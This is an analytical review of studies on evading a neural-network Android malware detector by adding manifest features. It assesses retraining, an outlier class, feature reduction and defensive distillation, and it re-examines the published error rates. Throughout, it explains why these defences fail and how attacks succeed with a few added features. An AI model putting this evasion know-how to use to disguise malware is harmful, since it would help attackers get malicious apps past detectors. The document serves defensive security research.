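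How Grosse and colleagues combined the errors within a batch also matters, but they do not say which method they used. If they averaged the errors, as many training programs do, 250 examples would produce a step about as large as 100 would, and neither explanation accounts for the 12-point gap between the two. If they added the errors, 250 examples would produce a step about two and a half times as large, which can overshoot in a network whose units switch on and off.

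Ordinary variation between networks may be enough to explain much of the pattern. At ratio 0.3, two of the undefended networks were nearly indistinguishable on unaltered apps:

| Units per layer | Accuracy | FNR | FPR | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 | 98.35% | 9.73% | 1.29% | 63.08% |
| 200 and 300 | 98.35% | 9.59% | 1.25% | 70.99% |

Their MRs still differ by eight points, which is more than either the best gain or the worst loss from retraining at this ratio. The comparison is somewhat unfair to retraining, because a retrained network starts from the original's weights and should differ from it less than two separately trained networks do from each other. Even so, resistance to this attack seems to depend heavily on details that hardly affect accuracy. A control run could settle the matter by giving the network the same extra batch with unaltered malware in place of the altered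 apps. Both versions would need repeating with several random draws. Grosse and colleagues report no such control, so their overfitting explanation remains a guess.

### Repeated rounds and the min-max objective

Grosse and colleagues ran one round of retraining, and they acknowledge that this is less than the method calls for. Ideally, they write, the defender would compute new altered apps for each retrained network, train on those, and keep going. In the worked example, repetition makes a real difference. Suppose that every round halves the effect of the features that the latest attack used:

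| Rounds of retraining | Additions the attack needs | Final logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 7 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 9 | −0.125 |
| 3 | fails after adding all 14 | 0.44 |

After the third round, the 14 useful features together close only 2.56 of the original gap of 3.0, so the network detects the app whatever the attacker adds. This result depends on the number of useful features being limited. Many of the real network's manifest features are names that occur in only a few apps and probably have little effect, but nobody measured how many useful features would remain after the attacker's first choices were gone.

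Researchers usually write the goal of the repeated procedure as a min-max objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S(X)} L(\theta, X+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights, $L$ is its error on one app, and $S(X)$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make to app $X$. For malware, $S(X)$ contains every choice of up to 20 manifest features that the app lacks. For a benign app, it contains only "no change". The inner maximization finds the change that most increases the current network's error, and the outer minimization searches for weights that keep the average error low despite these changes. The altered apps must therefore be regenerated whenever the weights change, whereas a single round of retraining uses apps altered against the network as it was before retraining.

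The altered apps would also contain more added features. In the worked example, the original attack stops at a gap of −0.4, where the error is 0.91. An attacker seeking the largest error would add all 14 useful features, for a gap of −4.4 and an error of 4.4. Training on that version would change how the network treats the ten reserve features in the first round, before any attacker had been forced to use them.

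The inner maximum can't be computed exactly for this detector, since there are about $10^{89}$ ways to choose 20 features from those available. In practice, retraining has to approximate it with an attack algorithm. A network trained against the greedy search could resist that search but still be fooled by a better one. The greedy search also adds a lot of computation, with up to 20 gradient computations for every malicious app before each weight update.

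Grosse and colleagues also recommend a method that requires less computation, which Ian Goodfellow and co-authors had developed for images. It adds a term to the training loss for inputs shifted a small step in the direction of the gradient, so the network trains on new adversarial examples throughout without a separate attack. The method would need some adaptation for app features, because they are binary.

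### An extra class for altered apps

The same five researchers tried another form of training on altered inputs in early 2017. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) reasoned that altered inputs come from a different statistical distribution than ordinary ones, and that a defender could detect the difference. They first tried a statistical test that compares two groups of inputs. On DREBIN, 50 altered apps were enough for the test to distinguish them from ordinary apps with confidence. But the test can't identify which apps in a group are altered, and a detector has to judge one app at a time. So they added an output to the network, an outlier class reserved for adversarial examples.

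Besides the different label, this training differs from retraining in when altered apps are introduced and how many are used. An ordinary network was first trained, and adversarial examples were computed against it from the training data. A new network was then trained with two-thirds ordinary and one-third adversarial examples in every batch. Altered apps were therefore present from the first update, and in far larger numbers than the 250 used in the earlier experiment.

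In principle, the extra class avoids a conflict between detecting altered malware and recognising harmless apps. A network trained to label altered malware as malware has to give less weight to the benign-looking features that the attacker added, which makes it more likely to misclassify harmless apps. With an extra class, it can learn to recognise the unusual combination of malicious features and added benign ones. The distinction between the two malware classes doesn't matter to the user, because a phone or an app store would block an app in either class.

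For DREBIN, they cut the feature list to 955, kept the two layers of 200 units and held out a tenth of the apps for testing. They let the attack change any of the 955 features, including those from the code, which made it stronger than the manifest-only attack. The network's accuracy on unaltered apps fell by 0.2 points from 97.7%, so it misclassified about 26 more of the roughly 12,900 test apps.

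Against an attacker with full access to the new network, the extra class did not make DREBIN apps harder to disguise within the attack's limits. The network seldom put the altered apps in the outlier class. The only gain was a rise of about 150% in the average number of changed features, from 2.3 to 5.8. This is a much larger percentage rise than any in the retraining experiment, but 5.8 changes is still very few. These figures are not directly comparable with the 14 or 15 additions in the original attack, because the shorter feature list gives each feature more influence and the attacker had more kinds of feature to choose from.

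The results look much better for attackers without access to the network's weights. To simulate one, Grosse and colleagues trained a substitute network on the same data, attacked the substitute, and gave the altered apps to the network with the extra class. They counted a result as correct if the network chose either the outlier class or the app's true class:

| How the attacker obtained the altered apps | Correct | Put in the outlier class |
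|---|---|---|
| Attack on a substitute without an extra class | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| Attack on a substitute with an extra class | 64.2% | 47.9% |

They take this as a sign that the defence withstands attacks that had beaten earlier ones. The 99.2% is less impressive than it looks, because the network had learned its outlier class from adversarial examples computed against an ordinary network trained on this data, and a substitute without an extra class is another such network. The test therefore comes close to measuring whether the detector recognises more examples of the kind it trained on. Performance fell steadily as the attack became less like the one used in training. When the substitute also had an extra class, the network put only about half of the altered apps in the outlier class. When the attacker worked on the defended network itself, the protection mostly disappeared.

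Their experiments on handwritten digits show the same dependence more directly and are the best evidence here that a network can overfit to one style of alteration. They used one attack that changes a few pixels a lot, much as the attack on apps adds a few features, and another that changes every pixel slightly. A network whose extra class was trained only on the second kind of alteration classified 9.6% of the first kind correctly. With the training reversed, the network classified 97% or more of the second kind correctly unless the changes were very faint. They could not run this comparison on DREBIN because only one of the attacks suited binary features. The digit network did poorly when the attack changed, whereas the retrained malware networks got worse against the same attack.

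Grosse and colleagues suspect that the extra class helped less on DREBIN because the features are binary or because malware and benign apps lie close together, since changing two or three features was enough to cross between them. They also concede in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks can defeat their approach. A few months later, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) challenged their premise by applying the same statistical test to small colour photographs altered by a stronger attack. The test failed even with 10,000 images in the group. That result concerns images and the group test, so it doesn't directly show how well the extra class would work on apps.

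The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects that the extra class had worked only on small networks with few classes, and that a defender needs examples of an attack before training the network to detect it. The first objection matters little here, because a malware detector has only two classes to begin with. The second applies fully to both the extra class and the single round of retraining. In both cases, the network trained on examples from an attack on an older network, and an attacker could then repeat the attack on the new one.

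## The other defences tried: fewer features and defensive distillation

Retraining gives a trained network more malware to learn from but doesn't change its input features. Grosse and colleagues also tried giving the network fewer features, and distillation, which changes the labels it learns from. The feature-reduction experiments appear only in the 2016 preprint. The conference version omits them as inconclusive, although most of the results suggest that using fewer features did harm.

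### Cutting the list by hand

Most of the 545,333 features are web addresses and component names, and many of those occur in hardly any apps, so a shorter list seemed to cost little. Grosse and colleagues hoped it would also make the network less sensitive to changes and leave an attacker fewer entries to add. They wrote three kinds of filter and trained new networks with two layers of 200 units on what each filter left:

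| Filter | Features left |
|---|---|
| Manifest features only | 233,727 |
| Drop the largest class (network addresses) | 234,845 |
| Drop the two largest classes (also component names) | 49,116 |
| Drop features below a frequency threshold, r = 1 | 177,438 |
| The same, r = 2 | 95,871 |
| The same, r = 3 | 60,052 |
| The same, r = 4 | 44,942 |

The preprint reports 49,116 features after dropping the two largest classes, but by the class sizes about 15,900 should remain. It also describes the frequency filter as keeping features that appear in at least r apps, which should remove nothing at r = 1. Grosse and colleagues probably kept features that appear in more than r apps, in which case about 368,000 features, two-thirds of the list, occur in only one app each.

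They then ran the feature-addition attack on each new network and compared the misclassification rate (MR) with that of the regular networks, which they put at about 62%. Most filters raised it. The manifest-only filter was the worst, with the attack disguising about 99% of the malicious apps that the network had detected. The r = 1 frequency filter lowered the MR by about eight points in one case, but not consistently across the networks. Two nearly identical undefended networks also differed by eight points, so that reduction may be chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the manifest-only filter's 37-point rise.

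The frequency filter probably had little chance of helping, because it deletes only rare features and the features the attack added most often were common manifest entries.

### Choosing features by mutual information

Grosse and colleagues also ranked the features by how much each one reveals about an app's class. Mutual information measures this by comparing how often each state $f$ of the feature (absent or present) occurs together with each class $c$ (benign or malicious) with how often chance alone would pair them:

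$$I = \sum_{f}\sum_{c} P_{fc}\,\log\frac{P_{fc}}{P_f\,P_c}$$

Here $P_{fc}$ is the share of apps with that combination of state and class, and $P_f$ and $P_c$ are the shares of each separately. If the feature is equally common in both classes, every fraction equals 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the sum is 0. If half the apps are malicious, and 60% of the malicious apps and 20% of the benign ones request some permission, the sum is about 0.125 bits with logarithms to base 2, compared with 1 bit for a feature that separates the classes perfectly.

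A feature can score high whether it is typical of malware or of benign apps. The ranking therefore also keeps features that make an app look harmless, which are the ones an attacker wants to add.

In the first experiment, Grosse and colleagues kept the $n$ highest-ranked features, with $n$ from 50 to 2,000, and trained at a malware ratio of 0.5. They disregarded networks with fewer than 250 features because these classified so poorly. Up to about 1,600 features, the false negative rate (FNR) was about 7%, close to the full network's, but the attack succeeded at least 70% of the time and needed only about 12.5 additions on average. Results were better between 1,500 and 1,900 features, and the misclassification rate (MR) fell to about 60% at $n = 1{,}700$. However, similar networks had very different MRs, so it would be unwise to read much into the best result.

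The comparison also depends on the baseline. Grosse and colleagues used a baseline MR of 62% with an average of about 15 additions, but in the undefended tests, the same design at ratio 0.5 had an MR of 69.35% with 13.47 additions. Compared with the undefended result, most of the reduced networks were about as easy to fool as the full one, and the network with 1,700 features had an MR nine points lower.

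The second experiment reversed the ranking to train on many features of equal importance, so that none would dominate. A feature's score depends only on how many malicious and how many benign apps have it, so all features that occur in one benign app and no malicious app have the same score. Grosse and colleagues kept all tied features, so the lowest scores brought in far more features than the highest had. These networks detected unaltered malware about as well as the original but were much easier to fool. With very few of the lowest scores included, the MR was above 90%. After that it varied between 70.1% and 87.6%, averaging 82%, and generally fell as more features were included.

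### Why a shorter list can help the attacker

Grosse and colleagues' explanation is that with fewer inputs, each one has more influence on the result. In the worked example of the attack, the malicious app had a logit gap of 3.0, which the attack closed by adding four manifest features, the best two worth −1.4 and −0.9. Suppose that half of the 3.0 came from code features and half from manifest features, and that a defender deletes the code features and retrains, which doubles the weights of the manifest features to make up for the lost evidence. The gap is 3.0 again, so the detector looks as good as before. But the attacker's two best features are now worth −2.8 and −1.8, so adding only those two brings the gap to −1.6.

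This fits the manifest-only result well, but the number of features can't be the whole explanation. The filter that dropped only network addresses left 1,118 more features than the manifest-only filter, a difference of half a percent, yet manifest-only was the worst case. Those 1,118 features are the API calls and permissions that the code uses. They provide evidence that an attacker limited to the manifest can't imitate, and a network that relies on them gives less weight to everything else. The reversed ranking also suggests that the number of features isn't the whole explanation, since it gave the networks more features than the ordinary ranking did and made them easier to fool.

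The network's robustness seems to depend on how much of its decision rests on features that the attacker can add. None of the filters aimed to reduce that share, and the manifest-only filter raised it to 100%. Grosse and colleagues advised against feature reduction as a defence, though they didn't rule out that a finer selection might work. Keeping only code features would have stopped this particular attack completely, but the preprint doesn't report trying it. That filter would also have discarded the permissions an app requests, and an attacker willing to add code could still have fooled the network.

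### Distillation and the temperature softmax

Researchers first used distillation to compress networks, by training a small network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one. These probabilities contain more information than the labels because they also reflect similarities between classes that the large network learned. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used the method for security and kept the two networks the same size. They reasoned that labels of exactly 0 or 1 train a network to give confident outputs even for ambiguous inputs, and that a network trained on softer labels would change its output more gradually around each training example.

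An ordinary trained network is often so sure of itself that its probabilities differ little from hard labels. Distillation therefore divides the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$F_i(X) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and as $T$ grows, the probabilities approach an even split. An app with a benign logit of 1 and a malicious logit of 3 has a malware probability of 0.88 at $T = 1$, 0.55 at $T = 10$, 0.52 at $T = 25$ and 0.505 at $T = 100$.

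Grosse and colleagues describe the procedure for the malware detector in three steps:

1. Run the training apps through the original network at a high temperature, and use the resulting probabilities as new labels.
2. Build a second network with the same layers and units.
3. Train it on the new labels, with the same temperature in its own softmax.

In the original defence, the second network then classifies new inputs at $T = 1$. Resetting the temperature changes how far apart the class probabilities are, but not which class is most probable.

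Soft labels carry less information with two classes than with ten. A soft label for a badly written 7 might give 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "1", from which the second network can learn that the two digits look alike. For an app, the label is a single number, the probability of malware. The second network can learn from it that an app is a borderline case, but not which other apps it resembles.

### The malware results

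Grosse and colleagues distilled the networks at ratios 0.3 to 0.5. The conference version gives the temperature as 10, which they chose because accuracy fell sharply at higher temperatures. It also reports that temperatures above 25 strongly harmed accuracy. They don't explain why, but the labels for malicious and benign apps may be so close to 0.5 at those temperatures that the second network has little to learn from.

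The largest improvement came at ratio 0.4, where the MR fell from 64.01% for the undefended network to 38.5%, a much bigger drop than any from retraining. Grosse and colleagues describe the remaining MRs as still around 40%. The attack added 14 features on average at ratio 0.3 and 16 at the other two ratios, compared with 13 to 15 for the undefended network. In the conference version, they call the improvement "often negligible" in the introduction but describe the drop as significant in the results section.

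Distillation also lowered the networks' accuracy on unmodified apps, from between 95.9% and 98.4% to between 93% and 95%. At ratio 0.5, the false positive rate (FPR) rose from 4% to 6.4%, or about 3,000 more false alarms across the dataset's benign apps. Grosse and colleagues describe the rise in the false negative rate as strong, and plot it without stating its size. Their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. An FPR of 6.4% by itself brings accuracy down to 93.9%. If the network at ratio 0.5 was the one with 93% accuracy, the remaining errors mean that it missed about 20% of the malware, up from 6.4% before distillation.

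The figures for ratio 0.3 are stranger. Grosse and colleagues describe the FPR there as "equivalent". If that means it stayed at 1.29%, then even at 95% accuracy the network must have missed about 87% of the malware, making it useless as a detector. If the FPR instead rose about as much as it did at ratio 0.5, the network missed about a third. Either way, the loss in detection is large, and it also affects the MR, which excludes malware that the network missed before the attack.

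### The image results behind the defence

Grosse and colleagues concluded that distillation worked less well on malware than on images, where it had cut the attack's success to around 5%. Papernot and colleagues had tested it on two networks of nine layers each, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs in ten classes. For each network and temperature, they took 100 test images and tried to turn each into all nine wrong classes, changing at most 112 features. The attack's success rates were:

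| Temperature | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The 5% success rate on photographs was measured at a temperature of 100, while the malware networks used 10. At 10, the attack still succeeded on 47.56% of the photograph targets, a 46% reduction from its success rate on the undistilled network. For malware at ratio 0.4, the success rate fell by 40%, from 64.01% to 38.5%, so distillation helped about as much as it did for photographs at the same temperature. Malware detection did not have the option of raising the temperature further, which on images never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 points.

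Papernot and colleagues attributed the results to smaller gradients. Distillation at a temperature of 100 raised the number of test photographs whose gradients averaged less than $10^{-40}$ from 8 to 7,908, out of 10,000. They took this to mean that the network had become smoother, so that an attacker would need larger changes to affect it. They also saw no obvious way for an attacker who knew about the defence to get around it. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also worked against a second attack, the fast gradient sign method.

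### How the defence failed on images

The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the tiny gradients to a simpler cause, oversized logits. During training, the softmax divides the logits by $T$, so the network learns logits about $T$ times as large as usual to fit the training labels closely. The defender then sets the temperature back to 1, and the oversized logits enter the softmax undivided. In Carlini and Wagner's copy of the digit network, the average total size of the ten logits was 5.8 without distillation and 482 with distillation at a temperature of 100. With logits that large, the softmax output is almost exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the others, and it hardly moves when the input changes slightly.

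They fixed this by dividing the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient. They also changed the rule for ranking pixels and searched over single pixels instead of pairs. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of the digit images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, under 5% of the image. Against a network without distillation, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner concede that this comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. Still, the results give no sign that distillation made the network harder to fool.

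Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed in August with a longer study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They built three new attacks, each measuring the size of a change differently, and all three succeeded against distilled networks on every image tried. The attacks needed somewhat larger changes than on undistilled networks. On digits, for instance, the attack that counts changed pixels changed 19 on average instead of 16. As the temperature rose from 1 to 100, the older attack failed more often, as Papernot and colleagues had found, but the size of the change needed by Carlini and Wagner's own attack did not depend on the temperature (the correlation was −0.05).

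They also fooled the distilled network without using its gradients. They altered images until an ordinary network misclassified them with high confidence, then showed those images to the distilled network. When the confidence was high enough, practically all of the images fooled the distilled network too. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that much simpler attacks also bypass distillation. Surveys such as *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) treat distillation as an example of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradient from an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

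One of Papernot and colleagues' own experiments fits this explanation. They replaced the hard labels with fixed softer ones, 0.9 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, and used no temperature. The attack still succeeded 86% of the time, and they concluded that distillation must work because real soft labels carry information about similar classes. But a network that matches the fixed labels has a gap of only about 4.5 between the correct class's logit and the others. That is far too small to flatten the softmax, so if the protection came from oversized logits, the fixed labels could not have produced it.

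### Does the same failure explain the malware result?

A detector with two classes behaves differently. As in the undefended network, the slope of the benign probability for a feature $X_j$ is $-F_0F_1$ times $\partial d/\partial X_j$, the feature's effect on the logit gap $d$, and the factor $F_0F_1$ is the same for every feature. A temperature in the softmax would only add another shared factor, $1/T$. A very confident network has a tiny $F_0F_1$, which shrinks every slope equally and leaves their order unchanged. The attack uses only the order and the sign of the slopes, so it should choose the same features as before. To see this in the worked example, suppose that distillation at a temperature of 10 multiplies the logit gap, and the effect of every feature on it, by exactly 10:

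| Features added | Gap, ordinary network | $F_0F_1$ | Gap, distilled network | $F_0F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.045 | 30 | $9 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.140 | 16 | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.222 | 7 | $9 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.249 | 1 | 0.197 |
| 4 | −0.4 | – | −4 | – |

On the distilled network, each feature moves the gap ten times as far, but the slopes at the start are nearly 50 billion times smaller. The attack still succeeds with the same four additions.

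Carlini and Wagner found a second reason the older attack failed on images, but it doesn't apply to malware detectors either, because they have only two classes. When an attack uses the logits of ten classes, a pixel can look like a poor choice because changing it raises the logit of a class that has no chance of being predicted, and larger logits make this problem worse.

The remaining possibility is that the slopes become so small that the computer rounds them to zero, in which case the attack finds no positive slope and stops before adding anything. For a large gap $d$, $F_0F_1$ is almost exactly $e^{-d}$. The smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic can store at full precision is about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$, which corresponds to a gap of 87. Some hardware rounds anything smaller to zero, and the rest loses precision gradually until about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, a gap of 103. The attack should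 therefore fail once the gap exceeds roughly 87 to 103, give or take a few units for the size of $\partial d/\partial X_j$. The limit would be only about 17 if the program computed the slope from the malicious output as $F_1(1-F_1)$, because $F_1$ rounds to exactly 1 at that gap.

Grosse and colleagues report neither the logits nor how often the attack met a zero slope, so we don't know whether the distilled malware networks reached such gaps. If distillation at a temperature of 10 made the gaps ten times as large, the limit of 87 corresponds to a gap of 8.7 in the ordinary network, or a malware probability of 0.9998. Neural networks often assign probabilities that high to easy cases, so underflow could have protected some of the malware.

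One argument against this depends on how Grosse and colleagues trained the first network. Papernot and colleagues trained both networks at the high temperature, so the first already had oversized logits for the second to copy. Grosse and colleagues write that they applied the procedure to their "originally trained classifiers", which suggests that they trained the first network at the ordinary temperature and raised the temperature to 10 only to produce the labels. A second network that reproduced those labels exactly, at the same temperature, would have the same logit gaps as the first, so its gradients would be no smaller.

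Underflow alone also does not easily explain the number of added features. It would protect the apps with the largest gaps, which usually need the most additions, by stopping the attack before it added any features. The average should therefore have fallen, whether it covers all attempts or only successful ones. It fell slightly at ratio 0.3, from 14.52 to 14, but rose from 14.84 to 16 at ratio 0.4 and from 13.47 to 16 at ratio 0.5. Something else probably contributed at the two higher ratios. The distilled networks may have given more weight to evidence of malware, which would also explain the extra false alarms at ratio 0.5. Alternatively, the easiest targets may have been among the malware that the networks no longer detected, and so dropped out of the count.

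A small change to the attack would show how much of the drop came from rounding. The program would compute the slope of the gap $d$ instead of the slope of $F_0$, and add the feature that lowers the gap fastest. This ranks the features in the same order without passing through the softmax, so nothing can underflow. If the MR on the distilled network at ratio 0.4 stayed near 38.5%, the network would really be harder to fool with this search, whereas a rise back towards 64% would mean the defence had only caused rounding errors in the attack's calculations. Neither version of the study reports this test, although the conference version came out more than a year after Carlini and Wagner's first paper. The conference version does acknowledge that an attacker who knew which defence was in place might get around it. Two years later, *Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*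 (2019) tested defences on the DREBIN apps again.

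## How much robustness the reported drops show

Distillation lowered the misclassification rate (MR) by as much as 25.5 points, and retraining lowered it by at most six. Neither drop measures how much malware a hardened network would still stop, because the MR leaves out malware that the network already misses before anyone alters it. Distillation also made the network miss more of this unaltered malware.

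### Counting the malware that the network still catches

The detection rate under attack combines both kinds of miss. It is the share of all malware that the network still flags after the attack:

$$D = (1-\text{FNR})(1-\text{MR})$$

The undefended network at malware ratio 0.4 has a false negative rate (FNR) of 8.13%, so it detects 5,108 of the 5,560 malicious apps. The attack then disguises 64.01% of those, which leaves 1,838, or 33.1% of all the malware. The five undefended networks with two layers of 200 units compare as follows:

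| Malware ratio | Detected before the attack | MR | Detected under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.8% | 78.28% | 18.0% |
| 0.2 | 91.3% | 63.49% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 90.3% | 63.08% | 33.3% |
| 0.4 | 91.9% | 64.01% | 33.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 69.35% | 28.7% |

Distillation cut the MR at ratio 0.4 to 38.5%. If the FNR had not changed, the distilled network would have caught 56.5% of the malware under attack. Grosse and colleagues describe the rise in the FNR as strong but give no number. The undistilled network caught 33.1% under the same attack. At an MR of 38.5%, the distilled network does better if it detects more than 53.8% of the unaltered malware, which means an FNR below about 46%.

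That margin is narrower than it sounds, because the accuracy figures allow an FNR that high. Malware makes up only 4.3% of the dataset, so a network's total error is 0.043 × FNR + 0.957 × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. The distilled networks had accuracies between 93% and 95%. At each accuracy, a low enough FPR would mean that the FNR was above 46%:

| Accuracy of the distilled network | Distillation is a net gain if the FPR is above |
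|---|---|
| 95% | 3.1% |
| 94% | 4.2% |
| 93% | 5.2% |

The undefended network had an FPR of 3.19%, and Grosse and colleagues say that distillation raised it slightly. If it rose by 2.4 points, as it did at ratio 0.5, the accuracy was at most about 94.7%. With an accuracy of 93% or 94%, the network would then have caught 38% or 52% of the malware under attack, a real gain. If the FPR rose only to 3.5% and the accuracy was 94%, the network missed about 62% of unaltered malware and caught less than 24% under attack, which is worse than no defence. A gain is more likely than a loss, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm one.

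The comparison also assumes that every malware author runs the attack. If authors alter only a share $a$ of the malware, the network catches $(1-\text{FNR})(1-a\,\text{MR})$ of the total. If the distilled network misses 20% of unaltered malware, it catches more malware than the undefended network only when authors alter more than 42% of all malware. If it misses 30%, the threshold rises to 69%.

### An undefended network that did as well

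Detection under attack has a blind spot of its own, since a program that flagged every app would score 100%. Any gain has to be weighed against the false alarms that come with it. One of the undefended networks makes a useful comparison, because it had about the same overall accuracy as the distilled ones:

| Network at ratio 0.4 | Accuracy | MR | Average additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 units, undefended | 96.6% | 64.01% | 14.84 |
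| 200 and 200 units, distilled | 93–95% | 38.5% | 16 |
| 200 and 10 units, undefended | 93.95% | 35.31% | 17.79 |

The network with 200 and 10 units was harder to fool than the distilled network, and the attacker had to add more features to evade it. With an FNR of 10.81%, it detected 57.7% of the malware under attack. The distilled network must have detected less than 56.5%, because its FNR rose above 8.13%. Shrinking the second layer therefore improved robustness at least as much as distillation did, with a similar loss of accuracy.

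Picking the best of 35 undefended networks makes that network look slightly more robust than it is. But the same shape also had an MR of 36.62% at ratio 0.5, so the result was probably not a fluke of one training run. Grosse and colleagues seem to have overlooked this result. They write that the attack misled this shape at least 50% of the time, which is true only at ratio 0.3.

### What the percentages are shares of

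The formula for $D$ treats the MR as a share of the malware that the network detected before the attack, but the published numbers fit a share of all 5,560 malicious apps better. At ratio 0.4, the published MR is 64.01%. Disguising 3,559 of the 5,560 apps gives that figure. No whole number of the 5,108 detected apps does, since 3,269 gives 64.00% and 3,270 gives 64.02%.

This holds for nearly all the networks. 33 of the 35 published MRs correspond to a whole number of apps out of 5,560, while chance would produce about 19 or 20 such matches. Grosse and colleagues define the MR as the percentage of malware samples that the network misclassifies after the attack but classified correctly before, which allows this reading. The abstract of the conference version also reports misleading the classifier for 63% of all malware samples.

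If the denominator is all malware, it remains unclear whether the count of disguised apps includes those that the network had missed from the start. The three possible readings give these results at ratio 0.4:

| What the MR measures | Undefended network detects under attack | Distillation is a net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Newly disguised apps, as a share of detected malware | 33.1% | if its FNR is below 46.2% |
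| Newly disguised apps, as a share of all malware | 27.9% | if its FNR is below 33.6% |
| All apps missed after the attack, as a share of all malware | 36.0% | whatever its FNR |

The wording of the definition suggests counting only newly disguised apps. But the network trained on manifest features alone had an MR of about 99%. If that figure were a share of all malware and excluded apps the network had already missed before they were altered, the network would have had to detect about 99% of unaltered malware. No other network in the study detected more than 95.5%. Only the original code or data could resolve this. Under every reading, the undefended network catches roughly a third of the malware, and the network with 200 and 10 units still matches or beats the distilled one.

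### Undefended figures that disagree

For the defence experiments, Grosse and colleagues promise to compare each hardened network with undefended networks of the same architecture and malware ratio. Their attack results already include those networks, but the undefended figures given alongside the defences are sometimes very different:

| Experiment | Malware ratio | Undefended MR | Average additions |
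|---|---|---|---|
| Attack results | 0.3 | 63.08% | 14.52 |
| Retraining | 0.3 | 73% | – |
| Attack results | 0.5 | 69.35% | 13.47 |
| Retraining | 0.5 | 69% | – |
| Feature selection by mutual information | 0.5 | 62% | about 15 |

The gap at ratio 0.3 is the most damaging because the main claim for retraining rests on it. Retraining with 100 altered apps gave an MR of 67%, six points better than one undefended figure (73%) but four points worse than the other (63.08%). The gap between the undefended figures is larger than the six-point gain, and Grosse and colleagues don't explain it in either version of the study. The conference version puts the undefended MRs at roughly 63% to 69%, a range that excludes 73%.

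Under attack, an undefended network with an MR of 73% and the usual FNR detects 24.4% of malware. Retraining would raise that to 29.8% if the FNR did not change. The undefended network in the attack results detects 33.3%.

The 73% may be a misprint. If it should read 63%, then retraining with 100 examples made the network easier to fool, which contradicts the sentence that reports the figure. The only 73% in the attack results is for a network with layers of 200 and 100 units at ratio 0.5, so the figure may instead have come from that network.

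More probably, Grosse and colleagues trained a new undefended network for the retraining experiment and it happened to be easier to fool. The 62% for the mutual-information experiment also suggests this, because no row of the attack results matches all three of that figure, its FNR and its average distortion. In that case the six-point gain comes from a fair comparison of one network before and after retraining. But it would also mean two training runs of the same design can differ by ten points.

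They may also have measured the 73% on a different set of apps, such as a small held-out sample, though nothing in the text supports this and the figures from the two experiments agree at ratio 0.5.

### Sampling error and training variation

Two kinds of chance affect these figures. Sampling error arises because a network is tested on a limited number of apps. For an MR of 63% measured on about 5,000 apps, the standard error is

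$$\sqrt{\frac{0.63 \times 0.37}{5{,}000}} \approx 0.7 \text{ points}$$

A six-point drop is far outside what sampling error of this size could produce, and so is the ten-point gap between the undefended figures.

Training variation arises because a network's final weights depend on its random starting weights, the order of the batches and which units dropout switches off. Testing on more apps doesn't reduce it. Measuring it requires training the same design several times, but Grosse and colleagues report one figure per configuration.

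The two undefended figures at ratio 0.3, 63.08% and 73%, allow a crude estimate of the variation between training runs. If they come from separate runs, their standard deviation is about 7 points. Retraining at this ratio was tested with 20, 100 and 250 altered apps. If retraining had no effect and each setting only added random variation of that size, the best of the three would on average look 5.9 points better than the typical result, which is almost the whole reported gain.

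Two data points give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, and a retrained network should vary less than two separate training runs do. The calculation therefore shows only that the published data can't rule out chance as the explanation for the gain. If the standard deviation is 7 points, a reliable test of a six-point gain would need about 21 networks trained with the defence and 21 without.

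The drop from distillation is better supported. At 25.5 points, it is two and a half times the largest disagreement between undefended figures, so training variation alone probably didn't cause it. However, Grosse and colleagues write that the MR fell to 38.5% "in some cases", which suggests that this was the best of several results at ratio 0.4.

### What the design leaves open

Grosse and colleagues reran the attack on each hardened network and published the settings in which their defences failed. Both count in the study's favour, though it has limits in other respects.

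Grosse and colleagues say only that they divided batches of 1,000 apps into training and validation sets. They don't give the proportions or say which apps the reported error rates cover. The tests seem to have covered all 5,560 malicious apps. An FNR of 9.73% is 541 out of 5,560, and a test on a held-out third of the malware (1,853 apps) or a held-out tenth (556 apps) could not produce it. Of the 36 published FNRs, 34 fit a whole number of apps out of 5,560. Since they trained until every malicious app had appeared at least once, the tests probably included malware that the network had trained on. Cross-validation, in which each app is tested by a network that did not train on it, could give the same denominators, but they don't mention using it.

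Networks usually make more mistakes on new data, so the FNR on unseen malware was probably higher than the published one. The attack might also succeed more often on unseen malware, because a network tends to be less confident about apps it has not trained on. Neither version of the study states whether the apps altered for retraining were also in the test. If the test covered all the malware, this overlap matters little, because so few apps were altered.

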